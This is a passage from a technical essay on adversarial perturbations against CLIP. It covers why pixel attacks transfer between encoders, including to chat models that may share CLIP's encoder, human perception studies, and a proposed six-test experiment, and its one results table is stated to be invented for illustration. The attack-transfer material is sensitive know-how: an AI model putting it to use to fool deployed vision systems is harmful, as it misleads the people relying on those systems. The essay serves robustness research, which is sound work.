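Any change to the pixels therefore has the same effect on both networks. But a perturbation $\delta$ added directly to the internal representation changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt H$. In 512 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.044, so the attack almost never has much effect on the second network.

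Experiments support this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones they were made to attack, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer. In language models, attacks on internal representations did transfer between versions fine-tuned from the same model, whose representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. They mostly failed between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05.

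Attacks on CLIP change pixels, so they are the kind that can transfer. But the proof applies to every pixel change, whether or not it has anything to do with deer, because two networks that compute the same function share all their mistakes as well as their concepts.

Real networks are only partly alike. To see what transfers between them, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the target's score with respect to the pixels in model $i$. Split it into a part $s$ that all the models share and a part $p_i$ of its own:

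$$g_i=s+p_i$$

Suppose the separate parts are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another. An attack along $g_1$ then affects a second model only through $s$. If $s$ and the separate parts all have the same length, the attack has half the effect on the second model that a direct attack would have. Now suppose the attacker uses the average gradient of $n$ models. The separate parts shrink in the average while $s$ stays the same, and the effect on a new model, as a fraction of a direct attack's, becomes

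$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1+1/n)}}$$

This is 0.5 for one model, 0.69 for 16 and 0.70 for 64, so nearly all the gain comes from the first 16 models.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, found a similar pattern with untargeted universal perturbations for CLIP. They tested each perturbation at 12/255 on nine CLIP encoders not used to make it. Averaged over eight datasets, a perturbation made with one encoder removed 48% of the nine encoders' accuracy, while those made with pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders removed 69%, 74% and 76%. CLIP models evidently share a large weakness that attacks can exploit.

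The algebra does not determine what $s$ contains. It may include the visible shape of a deer, a faint grain common in photographs of deer, or a blind spot caused by the networks' design. It may even come from interference, if similar training data makes concepts overlap in the same way across networks.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* suggests that an attack's success on other models depends heavily on training data. Three earlier targeted attacks had average success rates of 41% to 67% on ImageNet classifiers when the images were made with another ImageNet classifier, but only 9% to 28% when they were made with CLIP. CLIP recognises ImageNet's classes well, so the images made with it should have worked well too if the attacks mainly used broad concepts.

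How well an attack transfers also depends on the design of the networks. The copy of CLIP in that comparison uses a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. When the classifiers under attack were also vision transformers, starting from CLIP worked about as well as starting from the ImageNet classifier for two of the attacks and much better for the third, with 61% success against 28%. Huang and colleagues likewise found that attacks made with CLIP's convolutional encoders did poorly on its transformer encoders.

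Commercial chat models are not fully independent of CLIP either. Some may use CLIP's own image encoder, and their web training data probably overlaps with CLIP's. Gupta and colleagues also point to research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as models grow. A chat model and CLIP could therefore respond the same way to an altered photograph of an aeroplane because their training data or representations are similar, even if the perturbation contains nothing that people would associate with the target. Transfer to a small classifier trained only on labelled photographs of ten classes is harder to explain this way, so UnivIntruder's CIFAR-10 results are more informative than an equally high success rate on a chat model.

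### When people and models see different things

Huang and colleagues made universal perturbations that have recognisable content, although previous research had found that untargeted perturbations usually have none. Many of theirs look like buildings mixed with nonsense writing, and the more successful the perturbation, the clearer the picture. The content also depends on the training data, since encoders trained on satellite images produce patterns that look like satellite images.

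CLIP, though, matches these patterns with various unrelated concepts, such as things made of cheese, rather than with buildings. So a pattern that people can recognise may fool a model for a reason other than what they see in it. This also matters for the answers about transparent layers, because the part of a pattern that looks like a hen to an observer may not be the part that changes a classifier's label. But Huang and colleagues used an attack with no target, and they note that targeted patterns generally agree with what people see.

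Fort claimed only that an altered image looks like a dog "to the classifier", so an image in which people see only noise can still fit the concept hypothesis. But if people do detect the target class, the perturbation contains more than a peculiarity of one network.

### Pictures made from a description

One way to see what CLIP associates with a deer is to start from a nearly blank image and change the pixels until CLIP matches it to a description of a deer. The search doesn't have to preserve an original photograph or keep the changes small, so it can produce a picture of a deer if that is the easiest way to raise the score.

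*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) ran this search on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of CLIP. The result was mostly noise with ordinary CLIP, but with the adversarially trained versions it contained clearly recognisable features of what the text described, including famous paintings and public figures.

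One of their two training methods never uses text. For each photograph $x$, it first finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the unaltered photograph:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\big\|f_{\text{original}}(x)-f_{\text{new}}(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

Training then adjusts the new encoder to reduce this largest distance, so it learns to give each photograph roughly the embedding that ordinary CLIP gave it, even under attack. The new encoder therefore probably got its information about what a famous painting looks like from CLIP's embeddings rather than learning it from scratch. Training probably stopped many noise-like changes to an image from producing those embeddings.

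Croce and colleagues also compared the encoders with human judgements. People saw a reference picture and two others, and chose the one more like the reference. On one dataset of these choices, three ordinary CLIP encoders agreed with people 85% to 87% of the time. Adversarial training raised this to 91% or 92%, even though it used no human judgements. The researchers suggest that it suppresses non-robust features, so the encoder relies on patterns that mean more to people. If so, ordinary CLIP measures similarity partly by patterns that people do not use, and an attack can change those patterns without adding anything people would recognise.

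The noisy images from ordinary CLIP do not mean that it lacks a visual concept of the target, because Fort and Whitaker also used ordinary CLIP to make their pictures of volcanoes and of Cambridge in winter. Those pictures depended on the components at many resolutions. Without these components, combining random shifts and added noise during the search with several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture.

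A short calculation shows why the resolutions matter. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the full-size image, and let $U_r$ be the operation that enlarges an $r$ by $r$ component to full size. Each component changes in the direction $U_r^{\top}g$. Leaving aside the function that keeps pixel values within their range, the image as a whole then changes in the direction

$$\sum_r U_r U_r^{\top} g$$

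Fine noise averages out on a coarse grid, so it survives only in the highest-resolution terms, while a broad shape, such as the outline of a mountain, survives in nearly all of them. The search therefore favours broad shapes, although it can still use fine detail. The finished images have about the same balance between broad shapes and fine detail as natural photographs.

This preference contains no information about volcanoes or Cambridge in winter, so the content of the pictures must come from CLIP. That supports part of Fort's view, that ordinary CLIP has broad visual concepts which a search over pixels can reach. But Fort's original attack changed the pixels directly, which produces noise. An ordinary attack makes whatever changes raise the target's score fastest, and those changes evidently don't form a recognisable picture.

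Even a recognisable picture may match a description for the wrong reason. Fort and Whitaker had to steer the search away from images of text, because CLIP would otherwise favour pictures that spelled out the description. An image of the word "volcano" matches the description and makes sense to people, but it doesn't show what a volcano looks like. They also found some CLIP models particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason.

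### Neurons after adversarial training

Adversarial training can also make CLIP's neurons easier for people to interpret. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet for two more passes through the data, using a method similar to the one that needs no text. This raised the number of concept detectors (neurons that respond specifically to a concept people can name) from 42 to 159.

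They also measured how well individual neurons matched words. For each neuron, they recorded its activation on a large set of pictures, then compared these values with the scores that a CLIP model gave the same pictures for each of 20,000 common English words. They labeled the neuron with the word that matched best. Matches were closer after adversarial training, and they kept improving as the training perturbations grew, up to a budget of 4/255. Because the word scores came from CLIP, this test measures how well the neurons agree with CLIP and doesn't directly measure whether they agree with people.

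One reading is that ordinary CLIP mixes nameable concepts with fragile patterns, many of which adversarial training removes. If so, attacks on ordinary CLIP would often work through patterns that no one can name. But adversarial training changes the encoder, so the 159 detectors do not show what an attack does to the original encoder.

Another test by Gong and colleagues suggests that part of the improvement is in how easily people can see what the encoder uses, rather than in what it uses. They made saliency maps, which show the pixels that affect a score most, and counted how often the strongest point lay on the object named in the prompt. The share rose from 26% to 71% for maps made directly from the gradient, but only from 86.6% to 87.4% for maps from a method designed for CLIP. Ordinary CLIP apparently relied on the right object most of the time already, but its raw gradients, which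 an attack follows, were too noisy to show it.

Training at 4/255 also lowered average accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73% to 61%, and accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, from 63% to 19%. Some of this loss may come from training only on ImageNet's photographs. The training may also have removed patterns that were useful, as they would be if they were non-robust features.

### What people notice in small perturbations

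People rarely mistake an adversarial image for its target. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, ten volunteers who knew about adversarial attacks identified the contents of 100 altered pictures. Their accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points as the perturbation budget rose from 8/255 to 32/255, though the strongest perturbations were largely visible. The source class therefore remained clear, but the volunteers might also have noticed something of the target if the researchers had asked.

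Asking people directly can reveal weaker effects. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled machines and found that they could often work out which label a machine had given. But many of these images had conspicuous changes. In one set of handwritten digits, the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels and often obscured important parts of the digit. Other researchers have argued that the agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on the choice of images and experimental design.

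*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used fainter perturbations and better controls. The researchers made the perturbations with groups of ordinary image classifiers rather than CLIP. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the attacker's target. People chose the target about 4 to 9 percentage points more often when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and overall texture but removes its fit with the picture, which largely destroys its effect on a network.

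That experiment used a budget of 32/255, and the perturbation may have hidden parts of the original object. The next three experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. Each trial showed two versions of one photograph side by side, and people chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not explain their choice.

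In the most informative of these experiments, 389 people compared two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different target. For example, the picture might show an unrelated object, with one version altered towards "elephant" and the other towards "clock". People were asked to choose the more elephant-like version in some blocks of trials and the more clock-like one in others. They chose the version altered towards the class in question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. A preference for the less damaged picture could not explain this, because it would favour the same version whichever class people were asked about. The effect appeared for all four pairs of targets and grew with the perturbation budget.

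The effect on people is small, whereas the same kind of perturbation usually changes a network's label. If a person either detects the target or guesses, a rate of 56% means they detect it in only 12% of trials and guess correctly in half of the other 88%. People probably pick up only a small part of what the network responds to, or give it much less weight than the object in the photograph.

Still, the result is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are just accidents of one network. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it mainly to statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. They also found that the size of the human bias for each picture correlated with the response of a network they had not used to make the perturbations, and that networks that relied more on shape agreed better with people.

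Fort's images could affect people less than the images used in the experiments with people, or not at all. An attack on several networks at once favours patterns the networks share, whereas Fort attacked a single CLIP model and could exploit weaknesses specific to it. His attack may also have needed a smaller perturbation, and smaller perturbations bias people less. The experiments make it plausible that some faint perturbations contain a trace of the target's appearance, but they don't measure how large that trace is in an image made to fool CLIP alone.

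## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

No published study seems to have compared the five explanations on the same set of attacked images. The study proposed below combines published methods. It starts from Fort's experiment, adds the missing controls, and runs six tests on the same images.

### Images and controls

Fort's post describes attacks from an aeroplane to a frog, from an aeroplane to a deer, and from a cat to a "jet". The proposal covers all 90 ordered pairs of source and target among CIFAR-10's ten classes. A cat already has fur and four legs, so an attack that turns it into a dog could match many descriptions of dogs without adding anything, whereas an aeroplane has neither feature.

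For each pair, the experimenter attacks 400 photographs that CLIP labels correctly, at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which makes 36,000 attacks per budget across all pairs. Crawford and colleagues found that attacks tend to exploit bugs at small budgets and features at larger ones, so the experiment needs several budgets.

The attack should alter the original 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image, before it is enlarged to CLIP's input size. An attack on the enlarged image could add finer detail than any enlarged CIFAR-10 photograph contains. Features such as antlers may be invisible at 32 by 32 pixels, so the experimenter should repeat the study on STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's classes and has 96 by 96 pixel images.

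The most important choice is when to stop the attack. A long attack can push an image much closer to the prompt than any real photograph gets, and the image then matches other wordings almost automatically. To prevent this, the experimenter picks a random photograph of a real deer for each attack, measures its similarity to "a photo of a deer", and stops when the altered aeroplane reaches the same value. The attacked images and the real deer then match the prompt equally well, so any difference in how they match other descriptions must have another cause. Some attacks with small budgets won't reach that value, and the experimenter should report how many. A second set of attacks stops at a target probability of 90%, for comparison with Fort's attacks.

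Every test compares the attacked images with four other groups:

- unaltered photographs of the source class
- unaltered photographs of the target class
- the same source photographs, attacked towards a third class such as "frog"
- the same source photographs, with the deer perturbation added upside down

The images attacked towards "frog" show which effects any attack would produce. Veerabadran and colleagues used the upside-down perturbation as the control in their experiments with people.

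### Residual scores on new descriptions

This test asks whether an attacked aeroplane matches a description of a deer better than the description's closeness to the attacked prompt explains.

1. A language model writes twenty sentences about the appearance of each class, without using the class name.
2. The experimenter scores the sentences on photographs set aside for this purpose and keeps those that best separate the class from the other nine. People remove any sentence that is false.
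3. CLIP embeds the remaining sentences. The experimenter removes whatever they share with the attacked prompts and scores all the groups of images against what is left.

The descriptions must leave out the class name. *Waffling around for Performance* found that random descriptions can match or outperform those written by a language model as long as the class name stays in the prompt. To remove names, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, use a language model to replace each one with a broader category, such as "bird" for a species of auklet, and then a program to search for any spellings the model missed. For CIFAR-10, synonyms such as "stag" and "hound" would also have to be removed.

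But CLIP is much worse at recognising things from such descriptions than from class names, even in unaltered photographs. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, found that removing the class name cut one version's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.5% to 15.5%. Baron and colleagues saw a smaller drop with full sentences than with short phrases about single parts. On a dataset of pet breeds, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 44.2% with sentences and from 89.6% to 16.2% with phrases. If photographs of real deer barely match a description of a deer, an attacked aeroplane image's failure to match it is not evidence against the concept hypothesis.

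That is why the second step uses photographs to choose the sentences. When Gare and colleagues used images to choose from the same pool of phrases, accuracy without class names rose from 15.5% to 19.4%. With a larger pool, no limit on the number of phrases and 16 photographs per class, it reached 45.5%. People check the sentences because CLIP could also give a high score to a false one.

Let $d_k$ be the embedding of a new description of class $k$, minus the average embedding of all the new descriptions. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space that the ten attacked prompts span. The residual direction is

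$$r_k=\frac{(I-P)\,d_k}{\|(I-P)\,d_k\|}$$

and the residual score of an image with embedding $v$ is $v\cdot r_k$. It is important to remove all ten prompts and not just "deer". The attack also pushes the image away from "airplane", which could by itself improve the match with any description that points away from "airplane".

The attack's loss does not reward the residual score directly, but the score can still rise. Suppose the attack takes a small step along the gradient. With $J$ as the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, the embedding moves by approximately

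$$\Delta v\propto JJ^{\top}(t_{\text{deer}}-t_{\text{airplane}})$$

If $JJ^{\top}$ stretched every direction equally, the embedding would move only within the space of the prompts, and the residual score would not change. A rise in that score means the pixel changes that make the image match "deer" also make it match other facts about deer.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the result. They are averages for one pair of classes.

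| Images | Similarity to "a photo of a deer" | Residual score for deer descriptions | Residual score for aeroplane descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural deer | 0.27 | 0.060 | 0.005 |
| Clean aeroplanes | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| Aeroplanes attacked towards "deer" | 0.27 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Aeroplanes attacked towards "frog" | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.046 |

The attack has raised the residual score for deer descriptions by 0.015, which is 30% of the 0.050 difference between real deer and clean aeroplanes. For aeroplane descriptions, it has lowered the score by 20% of the difference between clean aeroplanes and real deer. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 across 400 images, each average has a standard error of 0.002, so a rise of 0.015 is very unlikely to be chance.

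About half of the rise, 0.008, also appears in the images attacked towards "frog". This might be because frogs and deer are both outdoor animals, or because any attack has this effect. Only the remaining 0.007 is specific to deer. It is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so the experimenter should look for the same pattern in other pairs before relying on it.

With these numbers, closeness of text embeddings would not be the whole explanation, because it predicts no rise. But the images would also be far from fully resembling deer. Counting labels would hide this, because the description with the antlers could still score highest.

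A residual score of 0.010 for the attacked images would mean that closeness explains all the transfer. A score of 0.055, with the frog images still at 0.010, would strongly support the concept hypothesis. The interference hypothesis predicts a small rise that also appears for descriptions of unrelated classes.

Even a large rise could not separate the concept hypothesis from fragile features, which can raise the residual score too.

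### False descriptions that are just as close

An attacked image can match a true description because of the description's meaning or because the description's embedding is close to that of the prompt used in the attack. Testing a false description that is equally close to the prompt would tell these explanations apart. If attacked aeroplane images match the true and false descriptions equally well, closeness is the better explanation.

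Suppose a true and a false description have the same cosine $\rho$ with the attacked prompt, after the experimenter has removed what all the descriptions share. The difference between an image's scores is then

$$v\cdot w_{\text{true}}-v\cdot w_{\text{false}}=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\,v\cdot(r_{\text{true}}-r_{\text{false}})$$

The attacked prompt has dropped out, so pushing the image towards it cannot favour either description.

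The test needs a false description that CLIP doesn't match to real deer, so negated sentences would be a poor choice. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that models like CLIP give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding. In one set of four-way questions, CLIP answered 82% correctly when the right answer described what was in the picture, and only 3% when it described what was absent. The embedding of "an animal without antlers" would therefore be close to that of the true description, and real deer would match both.

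Negated sentences are still a useful check on the method, since attacked aeroplanes and real deer should both match them about as well as they match the true versions. The scores won't be identical, though. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in CLIP's space that corresponds to negation, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) also reports that plain and negated sentences are close but separable.

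Changing a single detail in the description has the same weakness. Baron and colleagues asked CLIP to choose between descriptions of birds that differed only in the colour, shape or size of one part. CLIP was right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six options, and it averaged only 23% for shapes. Replacing "antlers" with "horns" might therefore make no difference even for photographs of real deer.

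A better method is to build the false description as a vector. The experimenter takes the deer prompt's own part, $w_{\text{deer}}$, and adds the residual direction of a truck description:

$$w_{\text{false}}=\rho\,w_{\text{deer}}+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;r_{\text{truck}}$$

This vector is exactly as close to the deer prompt as the true description is, but real deer should match it less well. There may be no sentence with this embedding, so the experimenter should also search a large collection of sentences for ones with similar properties.

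For each image, the experimenter records whether the true or the false description scores higher. Suppose the true one wins for 85% of real deer, 50% of clean aeroplanes and 52% of attacked aeroplanes. The attack would then have added almost nothing that matches the true description better than the false one. A figure near 85% for the attacked aeroplanes would favour the concept hypothesis or fragile features. The clean aeroplanes are the right baseline because one description may score higher on them even without an attack.

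The label-quirk explanation predicts that neither description gains much. The interference explanation predicts that the result depends on which concepts overlap, so the true description might gain more than the other for some pairs of classes and less for others.

### The nearest natural photographs

Both tests so far compare an image with text. The nearest-neighbour test instead compares the attacked image's embedding with those of real photographs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class. For each attacked image, the experimenter finds the 50 training photographs with the nearest embeddings and counts how many show the source class, the target class and the other eight classes.

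*Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) counted the neighbours of attacked images in each hidden layer of ordinary classifiers. In the first layers, most neighbours came from the image's true class. With attacks that limited the overall size of the perturbation, this often remained true near the last hidden layer. But the count included only photographs of the true and predicted classes, so it could not show whether an image was closer to something else.

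A count also doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that most attacked images were closer to real images of the target class than the average distance between the two classes. If that average were 10 and real deer were typically 4 apart, an attacked aeroplane 7 away from the deer would meet this standard, yet it would be farther from them than they typically are from each other. The experimenter should therefore compare the distance from the attacked image to its nearest deer in the collection with the distance from real deer outside the collection to their nearest deer in it.

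Moving an image's embedding along the modality gap takes it farther from all photographs. Measuring the distance between attacked images and real deer photographs with and without that direction would show how much of the distance comes from the modality gap.

The concept hypothesis predicts that attacked aeroplane images have about as many deer neighbours as real deer images do, at ordinary distances. If the attack only pushed the embedding towards the prompt, most neighbours should still be aeroplanes, because the rest of the embedding has not changed. If interference is the cause, the neighbours should be a mixture of classes and unusually far away. If the attack exploits fragile features, an image could have deer neighbours in the last layer but still have aeroplane neighbours in the early layers.

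An image can have the right neighbours without sharing visible content with them. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes how to alter an image until its representation nearly equals that of a completely different one, while barely changing how it looks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an earlier attack by Sabour and colleagues that does this at any chosen internal layer. The neighbour test is informative here only because the CLIP attack targets text and never uses a photograph of a deer.

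An adversarial image may be less likely to match the target concept by accident in every layer than in just one. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) introduced a classifier that looks up an image's neighbours in every layer, and attacked it by changing images of digits so that their internal representations resembled those of another digit. The successful images were ambiguous to people or had the other digit visibly drawn in. However, these attacks allowed much larger changes to the images and were tested on small networks.

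An experimenter could also turn the embedding back into a picture. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) did this for attacked images, using a generator that takes a network's representation as input. If pictures generated from attacked aeroplane images show deer as often as those generated from real deer images, the embedding holds more than a match with one prompt. However, the generator may fill in typical details of a deer from a weak signal, so a convincing deer would not show that the embedding contained those details.

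### Switching off the target's features

With sparse autoencoders, such as those that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP, an experimenter can test whether an attack depends on the same features as a real deer. The experimenter first uses natural photographs to find the features that respond much more strongly to deer than to the other classes, then measures how strongly the attacked aeroplanes activate them, compared with real deer and clean aeroplanes.

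To switch the features off, the experimenter subtracts them from the layer's activations $h$:

$$h'=h-\sum_{j\in D}f_j(h)\,n_j$$

Here $D$ is the set of deer features, and $f_j(h)$ and $n_j$ are the strength and direction of feature $j$. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Subtracting features keeps everything the autoencoder fails to represent. Rebuilding the whole layer from the autoencoder might change the label just because the reconstruction was poor.

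Joseph and colleagues used a similar method against attacks that use written words. Suppressing features that respond to writing made CLIP more resistant than the best earlier defences did. Across their three tasks, suppression worked best in the middle layers. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found that early layers of a larger CLIP model hold colours and simple textures, middle layers hold objects, and later layers hold whole scenes. Deer features are therefore most likely to appear in the middle layers, but testing every layer would also show where the attack first activates them.

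The experiment needs two controls. First, switching off the deer features in photographs of real deer should make CLIP stop labelling them "deer". Second, switching off an equal number of other features with the same total strength should have much less effect on either the photographs or the adversarial images.

The concept hypothesis and interference both predict that the deer features will be strongly active in attacked images of aeroplanes, and that switching them off will restore the label "airplane". This is because switching them off removes the signal for "deer" whatever caused it. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter also has to look at the features that the attack changed but that are rarely active in either deer or aeroplanes.

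Let $g$ be the gradient of CLIP's preference for "deer" over "airplane" with respect to the layer's activations, and let $\Delta f_j$ be the change in feature $j$. For small changes, the feature contributes approximately

$$c_j=\Delta f_j\,(n_j\cdot g)$$

to the change in that preference. Suppose the preference rises by 8 in total. If deer features contribute 6 of this, the attack works largely as a real deer would. If deer features contribute 2 and features typical of neither class contribute 5, interference is the better explanation. The remaining 1 is what the autoencoder cannot represent. These contributions would be more informative than a correlation between the attack's side effects and the overlaps at CLIP's output, because any push along the difference between two prompts affects the other classes according to their overlaps.

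Stevinson and colleagues tested interference more directly by training an artificial network in which one class direction was perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged. An equivalent experiment on CLIP would require further training, which might also change the features that the attack uses.

An autoencoder's features can be misleading when the input is unusual. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single token (a word or part of a word) in the text given to a language model could nearly double the overlap between the text's active features and those of an unrelated text. Linear probes trained on the models' own activations still detected the original topic, missing it at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The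 risk may be lower here, because those attacks targeted the autoencoder and an attack on CLIP targets its label. A probe trained on the same layer to recognise deer in natural images would provide a check.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) provides some evidence that the features also work outside ordinary photographs. It reports that classifiers built on such features in image encoders, and trained on ImageNet photographs, also worked on other pictures, such as sketches and artistic renditions. This finding may not extend to adversarial images, because a sketch of a deer still has a deer's shape, while an aeroplane image altered to match "deer" does not.

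A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the autoencoder may have no clear deer feature or may spread the concept over many features that also respond to other animals.

### Training a new model on attacked images

If perturbations towards "deer" contain patterns from real deer, a new model trained on them should be able to recognise deer. This test extends the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues to captions.

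1. The experimenter attacks every CIFAR-10 training photograph towards the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
2. Each attacked image gets a caption that describes its target, with varied wording.
3. A new image encoder learns from these pairs, starting from random weights. CLIP's text encoder stays fixed.
4. The new model classifies clean test photographs.

Many captions in a batch will describe the same class, so the training loss has to treat all of them as correct matches for an image with that target. Otherwise it would push the image away from accurate descriptions of its target.

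The trained model succeeds if it recognises real deer better than chance, as in the original experiment. A control model trained on unaltered photographs with the same wrong captions should do no better than chance.

The experimenter also needs to know how accurate a classifier could become if trained on successfully perturbed images. Crawford and colleagues altered images to match the internal representations of particular photographs from other classes, then gave the altered images those photographs' labels. A classifier trained on these images reached 81.5% accuracy on clean photographs, compared with 94.1% for one trained on ordinary data. Altering photographs of aeroplanes to match CLIP's embeddings of particular deer photographs would provide a similar reference for CLIP.

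CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the new model could succeed by learning ten patterns. A larger version of the experiment would use captioned photographs from the web and perturb each image so that CLIP matches it to another image's caption. The new model could then be tested on classes that no one chose as targets.

The fragile-feature explanation predicts success on clean photographs, while the label-quirk explanation predicts failure. The concept hypothesis also predicts success if the perturbation contains features that real deer share. The text-embedding explanation makes no prediction, because it concerns how a match spreads between wordings, not which pixels produce it. The interference explanation is compatible with either result, depending on whether its perturbations include parts of real patterns.

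If the image–text model fails, the perturbations may still contain something useful. Crawford and colleagues note that perturbations may use too few different features for a model to generalise from. The result may also depend on the training method, as Li and colleagues found when they compared supervised learning with methods that use no labels. The experimenter should therefore also train an ordinary classifier on the same images. If only the classifier succeeds, the perturbations contain usable patterns that the image–text model did not learn.

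### Crops, blur and other encoders

The last test measures how easily an attack stops working. The experimenter crops, flips, blurs and compresses the attacked images, then scores them again with both the old prompts and the new descriptions. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording and the cropping together in one comparison, and scoring every combination would separate the two effects. The same images are then classified by other CLIP encoders, some with the same design as the attacked encoder but different training data, and some with the same training data but a different design.

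Attacked images will probably do poorly on a blur test. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) removed fine detail from images and measured how much their CLIP embeddings changed. The embeddings of clean images and of images with random noise stayed stable even when little detail was left, but those of attacked images changed abruptly, even at an attack budget of 1/255.

This shows that the attack depends on fine detail, but fine detail in photographs of real deer may be informative too. Blurring a photograph of a deer leaves the animal's outline, so CLIP can still recognise it without that detail. A useful further experiment would remove the broad shapes from photographs of real deer and keep only the fine detail. If CLIP still recognised the deer more often than chance, the attack could be using the same kind of information.

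Like the other measurements, transfer to other encoders doesn't show what the perturbation represents. Successful transfer would rule out a quirk of one network, but not a flaw that several networks share.

### Predictions and ambiguous results

The table shows what each explanation predicts if none of the others applies. "Deer" stands for any target class and "aeroplane" for any source class.

| Test | Quirk of one label | Concept hypothesis | Closeness of text embeddings | Non-robust features | Interference |
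|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual scores | No rise | Rise close to the level of real deer | No rise | Rise, possibly large | Small rise, also for unrelated classes |
| True and false descriptions | Neither gains much | True ones win | Equal success | True ones usually win | Varies between pairs of classes |
| Nearest photographs | Mostly aeroplanes | Deer, at ordinary distances | Mostly aeroplanes | Deer possible in the last layer | Mixed classes, at large distances |
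| Switching off deer features | Little effect | "Airplane" returns, and few unrelated features have changed | No prediction | "Airplane" may return | "Airplane" may return, but many unrelated features have changed |
| Training on attacked images | Fails | Succeeds if real deer share the pattern | No prediction | Succeeds | Could go either way |
| Crops, blur and other encoders | Fails on other encoders | No firm prediction | No prediction | Fails under blur, may work on other encoders | May work on encoders with similar overlaps |

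Some combinations of results would leave the question open. For example, the concept hypothesis and the non-robust-features hypothesis both predict that the residual scores rise almost to the level of real deer, the new model learns to recognise deer, and blur destroys the attack. Choosing between them would then depend on what counts as part of CLIP's concept of a deer, which no measurement can settle.

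If the residual scores do not rise but training succeeds, two explanations may both be true. Fragile features would explain how the pixels move the image towards "deer", and the closeness of the text embeddings would explain why the image then matches "stag". If the residual scores do not rise and the autoencoder shows many small changes in unrelated features, interference may explain the move towards "deer", and the closeness of the text embeddings would again explain the match with "stag".

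If the residual scores rose for every class at once, as they might with images like the CLIPMasterPrints, that would not be evidence for any particular concept. The images attacked towards "frog" should reveal such a general rise, but they could not show whether it was hiding a smaller rise specific to deer.

The results would be hardest to interpret if every test gave a partial result. For example, attacked aeroplanes might have residual scores 30% of the way to those of real deer, have a few deer neighbours and weakly activate the deer features. Each attack might add a little of the concept, or a minority of attacks might add most of it while the rest exploit bugs. Averages can't distinguish these possibilities, so the experimenter would have to plot the scores for individual images and check whether the same images resemble deer on every test.
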